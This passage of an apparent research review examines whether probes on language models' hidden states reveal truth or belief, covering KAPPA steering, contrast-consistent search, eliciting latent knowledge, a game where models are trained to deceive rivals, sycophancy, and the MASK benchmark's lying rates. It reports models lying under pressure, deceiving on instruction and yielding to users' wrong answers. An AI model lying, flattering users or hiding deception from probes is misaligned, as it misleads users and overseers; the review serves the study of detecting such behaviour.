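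Suppose the knowledge probe gives four options the scores 1, 3, 0 and 0, and the prediction probe gives them 4, 1, 0 and 0. The model is about to choose the first option, although the knowledge probe favours the second. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the scores 1, 3, 0 and 0 as well. If W_k and W_p are the weights of the knowledge and prediction probes, and we leave out the constant terms, the new state is

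h′ = h + W_p (W_pᵀ W_p)⁻¹ (W_kᵀ h − W_pᵀ h)

The last bracket is the difference between the two sets of scores, and the rest of the expression converts it into a change within the prediction subspace. In practice, Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge scores by 10 or 30 to increase their influence.

The table gives accuracy in percent. KAPPA's results are a range because it was applied at one, three or six layers. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and the BBH questions test reasoning. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, used here with four answer options and no written reasoning.

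| | Llama 3.1 8B | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe | Qwen 2.5 7B | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 65.5–73.5 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 60.6–64.1 | 80.1 |
| BBQ, age | 59.9 | 72.3–76.8 | 89.1 | 83.2 | 83.9–85.5 | 92.5 |
| BBQ, religion | 67.6 | 68.8–76.5 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 80.1–80.5 | 80.3 |
| BBH, algorithmic | 45.1 | 49.2–50.1 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 51.5–53.6 | 55.4 |
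| GSM8K | 32.6 | 34.6–36.6 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 49.1–49.6 | 50.3 |

On TruthfulQA, the accuracy gap between each model's answers and the knowledge probe was about 20 points. KAPPA closed up to 86% of the gap for Llama but only a quarter of it for Qwen. On most tests of factual knowledge, the probe's accuracy was within a point of the model's own, so KAPPA had almost nothing to correct.

These gains are better evidence of a usable signal than anything in the triage study, because Park and colleagues tested on separate questions and chose prompts that reduced the models' preference for particular options. But the knowledge probe learned from thousands of labelled examples, and some of what it learned may be patterns in the test questions and answers. On many BBQ questions the right option is "undetermined", which Qwen chose too rarely, and a probe can learn from the labels that this option is often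 right. TruthfulQA has a similar weakness, because the wording of its answers partly reveals which ones are right. The paper doesn't compare KAPPA with fine-tuning on the same labels, which would show whether access to hidden states was necessary.

KAPPA also makes a model follow the probe when the probe is less accurate than the model. On GSM8K, Qwen3 14B was right 63.5% of the time and its knowledge probe 56.6%. KAPPA lowered the model's accuracy to between 53.0% and 61.3% and increased its agreement with the probe.

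The subspaces transferred poorly between datasets, and the benefits were small when models answered in their own words. Qwen's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. The knowledge probe found the right option for only 50.3% of the same kind of problem as those in GSM8K, far below Qwen's original 91.6%, so most of what Qwen can do in mathematics evidently isn't in the hidden state before it starts writing.

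### Likely answers instead of true ones

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that probes and steering directions may have little to do with concepts such as truth. They define an answer basin as the set of all continuations that give the same answer, and its mass as their total probability. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" belong to the same basin. They hypothesize that probes mostly measure an answer's mass. A probe would then seem to detect truth whenever the true answer is also the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

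To test this, Yu and colleagues trained probes without using any right answers. Each training pair consisted of two wrong answers to a science question, and the probe learned to pick the one the model gave more probability. On new questions with four options, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B chose the right answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for scoring each answer by the average log probability of its tokens. This baseline is weak, however. Yu and colleagues measured the model's preference between answers from the probabilities of the option letters, so the probe may just have recovered what scoring by those letters would have shown directly.

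They also trained probes on right and wrong answers in the usual way, but selected the training questions by which answer had more probability mass. Probes trained on questions where the right answer had more mass did better than the same baseline, while those trained on questions where a wrong answer had more mass did worse. This happened in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, although the labels were correct in both cases.

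Steering showed a similar reversal. The experiment took a single direction, built from the difference between right and wrong answers, and added it to Gemma 3 4B's hidden states. This favoured the right answer when the model already preferred it, and the wrong answer when the model preferred that one. A direction like this would strengthen confident mistakes. But the experiment covered only one model and two datasets, and the direction was built only from questions where the model gave the right answer more probability, so it could hardly have separated truth from probability.

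Probes can probably detect more than the probability mass a model assigns to an answer. On GSM8K, where a model wrote out its reasoning, a probe trained on questions where the wrong answer had more mass still picked the right answer 70.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for a probe trained the ordinary way. A probe that detected only mass should have learned to favor unlikely answers and done far worse.

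The results on TruthfulQA are also hard to explain by probability mass alone. In Cho and colleagues' tests of Mistral 7B, the output scores were close to chance, and the probe did far better. The popular answer to a TruthfulQA question is often false, so a probe might learn to prefer unlikely answers, which would explain why such probes fail on ordinary questions. But reversing the output scores would not have helped here, so the probe must have used something they lacked, whether truth or the wording of the answers.

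### What a correction reveals about the gap

A fixed direction that improves answers may only have moved the threshold. If w is the list of weights that turns the last hidden state h into a logit margin, adding α times a direction v gives

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The added term is the same for every question, so it doesn't change their ranking, and the edit has the same effect as moving the cut-off. An edit at an earlier layer can affect questions differently, but it may still act mostly as a uniform shift. Without the false-alarm figures missing from the triage study, we can't tell whether the best setting caught 15 more hazards by making Qwen more likely to raise an alarm about anything. If it did, the result is not evidence of hidden medical knowledge.

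KAPPA can change the ranking because its edit depends on the question. Its success on Llama shows that a linear probe could read information from the hidden state that improved the answers once KAPPA put it in the part that determines the model's choice. We would expect this if the model's own readout had missed the information. It doesn't show that the model had already judged the answer to be true, since the labels taught the probe what to look for. A useful control would be to train the knowledge probe on an irrelevant rule, such as always favouring the longest option. If KAPPA made the model follow that rule just as readily, its success would show that it can control the answer, but would be little evidence of what the model knows.

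A failed correction is even weaker evidence. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, simple edits at the random heads did almost nothing, but trained edits at the same heads worked very well. Someone who had tried only the simple edits would have wrongly concluded that editing those heads couldn't make the model more truthful. The same doubt applies to the triage failures. Basu and colleagues suggest that changing the model's weights, or editing several layers at once, might succeed where their methods did not.

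## Truth, belief and what a probe measures

Many papers describe a successful probe by saying that the model knows or believes something it doesn't write. The argument behind this has three premises:

1. A probe can separate true from false statements that were not in its training set.
2. The best explanation is that the model represents whether statements are true.
3. What a model represents as true is what it believes.

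If all three conditions hold, a model that asserts something its internal state marks as false is contradicting its own belief. Azaria and Mitchell's title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, is justified only if all three conditions hold.

### Probes that fail on "not"

The probes in that paper worked on unfamiliar topics, but almost none of the statements contained a negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30B and also tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers.

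| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated facts | other topics | 37–41% |
| Negated facts | all topics, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |
| Statements about companies | other topics | 72–77% |
| Negated statements about companies | other topics | 43–56% |
| Negated statements about companies | all topics, plus negated facts | 57–63% |

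A threshold offset can't explain an accuracy of 37%. About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe that gave them all the same answer would be right about half the time. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18%, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Even probes whose training included the original, positive versions of the test facts did little better than chance.

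Better training data might fix this. Orgad and colleagues' error detectors also failed on new datasets, but Cho and colleagues got much better transfer by training on several datasets together. More varied training data may also help with negation. Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a probe trained only on positive statements mixes a general truth signal with one that depends on whether the statement is negated, and that adding negated statements separates the two. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against particular probes than against a general truth signal.

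However, we can check transfer only on statements whose truth we already know. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this excludes most of the questions we want a probe for, such as whether a higher minimum wage will raise unemployment. The tests may also leave out the situations that matter most. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that probes' accuracy dropped sharply on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

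### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people think instead of what the model represents. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of them is true, so a probe that detects truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1.

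The method takes the model's hidden state for each text. It then subtracts the average state for all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the two texts, training minimises

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. But a probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no) is above 0.5.

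The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so the lowest possible score is 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann note that the confidence term pushes every output towards 0 or 1, so the outputs can't show how confident the model is.

Burns and colleagues' most direct test of hidden knowledge used prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. A model that imitates its context should answer wrongly after such a prompt, even if it represents the right answer. For the model UnifiedQA, these prompts lowered the accuracy of the output probabilities from 80.4% to 70.9%, even with an adjusted cut-off. The accuracy of CCS was 82.1% without these prompts and 83.8% with them. We would expect this if the prompts changed the model's answers without changing what it represents as true. But most of the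 other models were not misled by the prompts, so the evidence comes largely from one model.

### Other features with the same consistency

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, not only truth, satisfies the two terms perfectly. Such a feature, h, is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. For example, h could be 1 when the question has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, the consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0 because one of the two outputs is always 0.

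The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute every such feature from real hidden states, or that training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training does find by giving Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS identified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance, but in many runs it separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

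Real datasets don't contain such words, so the next experiment added a character, Alice, who thought the review was positive or negative. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probe may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

A third experiment makes that explanation less likely. The model had to classify the topic of a text after seeing examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Alice gave no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given, and the rest found the right topic. These probes differed only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods classified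 most of the company texts correctly.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a simpler failure when they tested CCS probes on LLaMA 30B with pairs made of a plain statement and its negation. The probes reached very low losses, but their accuracy was 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, the average output was at least 0.97 for plain statements and at most 0.04 for negated ones, so the probes had mainly learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this step also assumes that once the most prominent difference between the two texts is gone, the next most prominent one must be knowledge.

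Stricter consistency rules, such as rules for "and" and "or", would exclude some of these features. But Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that consistency could ever isolate truth. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model may represent the beliefs of people it writes about, which can be as consistent as the model's own.

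Burns suggested in 2022 that there may be only a few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because predicting text on the internet would require a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Neither side has counted these features. Training a probe with labels excludes arbitrary features like "Banana", and an ordinary labelled probe worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. It is still difficult to separate truth from what well-informed people believe, because the labels fit both.

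### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains this difficulty with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what the vault's camera will show under each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. The video would look perfect, but the AI could predict it only by representing the tampering in some way.

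The owners therefore train a second system, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the AI's internal state. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get all of those right:

- The direct translator finds what the AI represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

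The two reporters disagree only when the tampering fools people, which is when the owners need a reporter. More training examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because both already fit them perfectly. If people mislabelled even a few examples, the human simulator would fit the labels better, since it would make the same mistakes.

A truth probe is a simple kind of reporter. A benchmark like TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is often false, can separate truth from common opinion, but not from what the benchmark's creators could check. A linear probe's simplicity makes it less likely to simulate a person's reasoning itself, but the language model may already compute what a person would think, in which case the probe only has to read it.

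The thought experiment shows that the training data would not decide between the two reporters, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two situations that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward by responding to any difference between the two situations, including one unrelated to the diamond.

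### When a representation counts as a belief

A probe that tracks truth still might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's advice. These forecasts depend entirely on the advice, but the uncle believes the opposite and buys his own shares accordingly. A probe can likewise turn a model's hidden states into accurate answers that the model itself doesn't treat as true.

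In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein, the two philosophers who wrote the critique of CCS, propose four conditions that a representation should meet before we call it a belief. They treat each condition as a matter of degree.

**Accuracy.** The representation should usually be right about things the model has had a good chance to learn, but it may be wrong about others. Similarly, we can credit a stranger with beliefs about the furniture in a room without assuming they understand quantum computing. On easy questions, many other properties also coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online.

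**Coherence.** It should give consistent answers to combinations of statements and to statements that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The probes that failed on negation did not meet this condition.

**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading a model's beliefs work on different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition for practical reasons, because without it we couldn't read beliefs on subjects where we don't have the answers. An earlier study found different truth directions for positive and negative statements about cities, which they count as weak evidence against uniformity.

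**Use.** The model should use the representation as a belief when it produces its output. For example, a model might recommend a $50 record player over a similar $75 one to someone who wants to save money. If a researcher edits the model's internal state so that it represents "75 is bigger than 50" as false, the model should start recommending the $75 one.

Use is the hardest condition to test, because what a system does with a belief also depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would give different answers. The uncle's reversed advice fails this condition, and the conclusion that a model speaks against its belief depends on it more than on the other conditions. Steering experiments like those in the previous section provide some evidence of use, but a direction that changes answers may only move the threshold.

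Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a language model could have beliefs even if it is trained only to predict the next word. They say critics who rule this out confuse what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and tracking the truth often helped them reproduce. Representing truth might similarly help a model predict text, but experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

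*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) proposes a looser account, arguing that strict definitions exclude many beliefs that real people hold. It requires only that a system respond to new information, categorise new beliefs as they develop and show some logical consistency. By this standard, a model that changes its answer when a user corrects it may have changed its belief. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be within a conversation, and experiments on role-play and disagreement show why this matters.

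### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe trained on honest answers faces a version of the diamond problem. If the model always answers truthfully in the training examples, the labels for "what is true" and "what the model should answer" are identical. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a game. The prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

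| Who asks | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained only on the ally rows gets the same labels whether we call it a truth probe or an expected-answer probe. On the rival rows, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer add up to 1. If the probe follows the expected answer, it will score far below chance as a truth probe, even if the hidden state still contains the truth.

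Jayabahu trained several models to play the game by rewarding the desired answers, and told other models to deceive rivals. Each model replied with one of two letters, whose meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a particular letter. The table gives the probe's AUROC for the secret bit at the final layer when a rival asked.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
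|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, gave all rivals the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded, gave all rivals the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a linear probe could still find the truth, so an AUROC of 0.006 doesn't mean the model had learned to hide it from the probe. The bottom two rows show that a probe trained on allies doesn't always invert, so the training data don't determine whether it will. In the inverting models that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, the ally-only probe had a perfect score at some earlier layers and inverted only closer to the output.

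The remedy has weaknesses. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples, and it needed labelled examples of deception, which an overseer won't have for a model nobody has caught deceiving. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may just read a copy of it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 in an instructed Gemma model, but only in the deeper layers. The probe can't simply have read a copy of the bit from the prompt in that version, but no model there deceived rivals reliably.

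A probe's accuracy on honest answers doesn't establish what it measures. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama 3.1 8B under one wording of the instructions. The first was trained on that wording, and the second was trained on another wording and used without retraining. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. Across the 14 wordings tested, scores on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when the probe was retrained for each wording, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 when the second probe was used throughout. Someone who saw only the retrained probes' scores might have concluded that the instructions changed how the model represents truth.

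The game also provides no evidence that the models used the signal that the better probe detected. When Jayabahu added directions to the hidden states of an instructed model, the ally-only probe's direction changed the answers much more than the direction from the probe trained on both. When the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-only direction, depending on the strength, and from 37% to 52% with the other. But each intervention added the same amount on every trial, so even the larger effect could be a bias towards one answer.

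Jayabahu notes that other studies from 2026 report average scores of about 0.37 for probes on deceptive models, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused them. The experiment shows that a score below chance is not enough to conclude that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

### Playing a character

A model playing Charles Darwin may assert that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, as many scientists of his time believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether role-playing also changes how a model internally represents such claims. The study used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B with 15 characters, ten historical and five invented to represent an era. Each character had 120 false statements that they would have believed and 120 on similar topics that they would have rejected.

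The researchers trained truth probes on ordinary factual statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also tested the models' commitment to false claims by putting one in a model's own reply and then asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

Instructions to play a character changed what the models wrote but had little effect on the probe's readings. The table shows three stronger methods on Llama. The first fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character. The second, called Open Character Training, also trained it to prefer answers based on a written description of the character's worldview and to describe itself in character. The third trained the model on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, a broad change in behaviour that can follow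 training on narrow harmful material. It involved no historical character, so it used different statements, many of which denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

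The model trained on answers in character defended 64.9% of the true statements that its character would have accepted, but only 14.2% of the false ones. It often retracted the false claims while staying in character. The low rate for false statements supports the probe's reading, and the model seems to have learned to express Darwin's views without relying on them.

The other two rows are less comparable than they look. The shift of 0.28 comes from the statements about atrocities, which moved the most, but the 390 claims behind the 56% cover all 13 categories, including harmless ones. For Open Character Training, the detailed results give a shift of 0.124 at layer 30, relative to the statements the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues found that at that layer a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-format text. At layer 56, where the probe did work,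 the shift was 0.201.

These three results also come from probes retrained on each altered model, a practice that gave misleading results in Jayabahu's game. Sturgeon and colleagues checked them with probes trained on the original models. The effect of emergent misalignment was at least as large with these probes, and the shift in the characters' false beliefs after Open Character Training remained. That training had also seemed to lower the scores of modern truths that the characters would have rejected, but this drop disappeared with the original probe. The model's behaviour did change, since it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

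The probe may also detect plausibility instead of truth. After Llama was trained on answers in character, the characters' false beliefs had an average probe score of 0.43. Training had raised the average by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 before any role-play, well above the score of the average false statement. A claim that educated people once sincerely made is more likely to appear in text than an ordinary falsehood, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to this. The probe's scores only weakly predicted which claims the models would defend (a correlation of 0.21).

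### When a user disagrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt a user's stated view even when the view is wrong. The model often gave the right answer a moment earlier, so it may be saying something it doesn't believe in order to please the user. It may also have changed its belief, because the user's claim is evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes two ways to tell these explanations apart. If a model adopts a false claim just as readily when it comes from someone other than the user, at least part of the effect is ordinary updating. If the model is adjusting its answers to please the user, they should differ when the user can't see them.

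In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated what a user does, such as asking again or objecting, from any answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5 7B first answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. It then received one of several follow-up messages.

| The user's follow-up | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 |
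| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The model mostly followed whatever answer the user supplied, and an objection from the user made little difference to how often it accepted a correction. When the user objected without supplying an answer, the model gave up 71 right answers and corrected only 12 wrong ones.

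Tran also measured how well four scores separated right from wrong answers, before and after the user objected and suggested a wrong answer. The probe was trained only on first answers, and its scores are for questions it was not trained on. The AUROCs are for 195 of the questions.

| Score | First answer | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states | 0.564 | 0.729 |
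| Probability of the answer, adjusted for length | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer, was the only one of the three good scores that stayed good. When the model abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. The model adopted the user's answer and then gave it a low probability of being true. This is better evidence than the probe provides that the model spoke against its own assessment, and it comes entirely from the output.

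The probe instead seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept. When the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, the probe's score rose by 0.38. That figure is inflated because the probe had been trained on the same questions and scored almost all the wrong first answers near 0, so their scores could only rise. The rise was still 0.32 on questions outside its training set. Some of this could be a threshold offset, a general upward shift in scores on the second turn, but an offset can't explain why the probe's AUROC fell after a wrong suggestion.

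The rise on unfamiliar questions also appeared in Llama 3 8B, but not reliably in four other models. Tran argues that scores which respond to different messages can't all measure a single underlying confidence. That seems right, but the model could still have a single belief that several of the scores measure poorly.

To show that a model is suppressing what it knows, a study must first establish that the model knows the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models will try to prove false theorems, uses a weaker check. When its researchers asked Qwen3 4B to disprove the false statements instead, it tried 97.7% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model did not sincerely believe the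 statements. But a model with no view on them would also attempt whichever task it was given.

Hidden states can show how strongly a model leans towards the user's answer while it reasons. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each sentence of a model's reasoning. For two Qwen models, the probes did no better than predictions from the text when all sentences were included. On only the sentences with the strongest commitment to the user's answer, the probes did better by 5.1 and 3.1 percentage points. The probes did worst on a Falcon model, at 67% to 73% accuracy, and the researchers suggest that its sycophancy may be visible mostly in its wording.

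The same researchers trained probes to predict the ratio between the output probabilities of the right answer and the user's wrong one. Such a probe can give a running estimate of which answer the model is about to give. It can't show that the model's internal state disagrees with that answer, because it was trained to predict the model's own output.

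## Mistakes, confabulations and lies

A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has made a false statement, but not necessarily a dishonest one. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate accuracy from honesty. A model is accurate if what it believes is true, and honest if what it writes matches what it believes. Either can fail without the other:

| The model believes | The model writes | Accurate? | Honest? |
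|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | yes | no |
| Sydney | Canberra | no | no |

In the second row, the model may have learned the mistake from web pages that repeat it, so its false answer is honest. The answer in the last row is true but dishonest, because the model has the same mistaken belief and writes the right answer by accident while trying to mislead the user.

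A model may also have no settled belief about the capital and still write "Sydney" as confidently as if it knew. This is a confabulation rather than a lie, because the model has no belief for the answer to contradict.

Ren and colleagues follow a standard definition of lying, which requires the speaker to intend the listener to accept the statement as true, so a model writing a story about a character who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia isn't lying. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave out intent because it is hard to establish. They look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them.

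### What the early probes found

Azaria and Mitchell's title claims that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying", but their probe only tested whether statements were true. Their explanations for why a model writes falsehoods it can recognise don't involve a motive. One is that the model commits to a word too early, as GPT-4 did in its mistake about Pluto. They add that a single wrong answer can be more probable than any one wording of the right answer, and that random sampling sometimes picks a bad word. In all these cases, the model may represent the sentence as false only after writing it.

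The probe also did worse on sentences that a model had written itself, where a lie detector would be needed. Azaria and Mitchell had the model OPT-6.7B write 245 factual statements, of which 49% were true. The probe's accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and it classified about 70% of the statements as true. Azaria and Mitchell suggest the probe may have accepted anything that sounded plausible. A better cut-off raised its accuracy to 71% at best, while GPT-4 was 84% accurate from the text alone.

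In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined what kinds of disagreement lay behind such results. They compared a linear probe with the output probabilities, took the confidence of both into account, and distinguished three classes:

- **Confabulation:** the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe and the output do well on different questions.
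- **"Deception":** the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong.

The quotation marks are theirs. They took the word from earlier work and say in a footnote that they make no claim about a model's intentions.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the model GPT-J. BoolQ contains general yes-or-no questions, SciQ contains science exam questions with one right and one wrong option, and CREAK contains claims to be judged true or false. The last row uses a weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities.

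| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. On SciQ, combining the two scored 1.9 points higher than the probe alone. Adding the output should not have helped if it had only concealed what the probe found.

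Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many cases where the probe was wrong. The output's accuracy on CREAK was close to chance, so a threshold offset could be a simpler explanation. Azaria and Mitchell had found that OPT-6.7B favoured the word "true" regardless of the statement, although its accuracy was still only 54% after they corrected for this. Liu and colleagues thought that a better prompt might change the results, especially on CREAK. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the other model in the study, its output on CREAK went from 12 points behind the original model's probe to 4 points ahead. Because ordinary training improved the output this much, its earlier errors were probably not deception.

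GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters) are small, old models, and neither was trained as an assistant. The rarity of "deception" in them is weak evidence about current models, which have had much more training in what to say and what to withhold.

### Lying under pressure

Ren and colleagues tested newer models with MASK, a benchmark of 1,500 examples that measures a model's beliefs and statements from text alone. Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. Separately, the researchers ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers are inconsistent, they record the model as having no belief, so its statement can't count as a lie.

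*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts set up a situation where a well-known fact is inconvenient, or ask the model to stand by an earlier falsehood. Others ask it to make up statistics, write disinformation, or finish a draft that already contains falsehoods. In the sixth kind, the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else.

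Ren and colleagues list exact lying rates for ten models. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, since many replies were evasive. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Part of the second correlation may come from the scoring. Larger models gave consistent answers to the neutral questions more often, and only a model with a consistent belief can be counted as lying, so a small model that contradicts itself gets a better honesty score. The result still shows that a model can learn more facts without becoming more honest, so benchmarks of factual accuracy are a poor measure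 of honesty.

As a check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a question designed to remove the pressure. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. In a sample of 150 examples, labels based on human judgments matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time, so some of the recorded lies are probably labelling errors.

MASK is good evidence that many models contradict what they say under neutral questioning, but weaker evidence that they intend to mislead. Ren and colleagues built that intent into the scenarios but did not test for it separately. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model may treat such a scenario as role-play, and they give as an ambiguous case a MASK example in which the model is privately given facts. They also found that some prompts seem to change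 what a model believes, which would make its new statement honest. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding prompts that claim to present new evidence.

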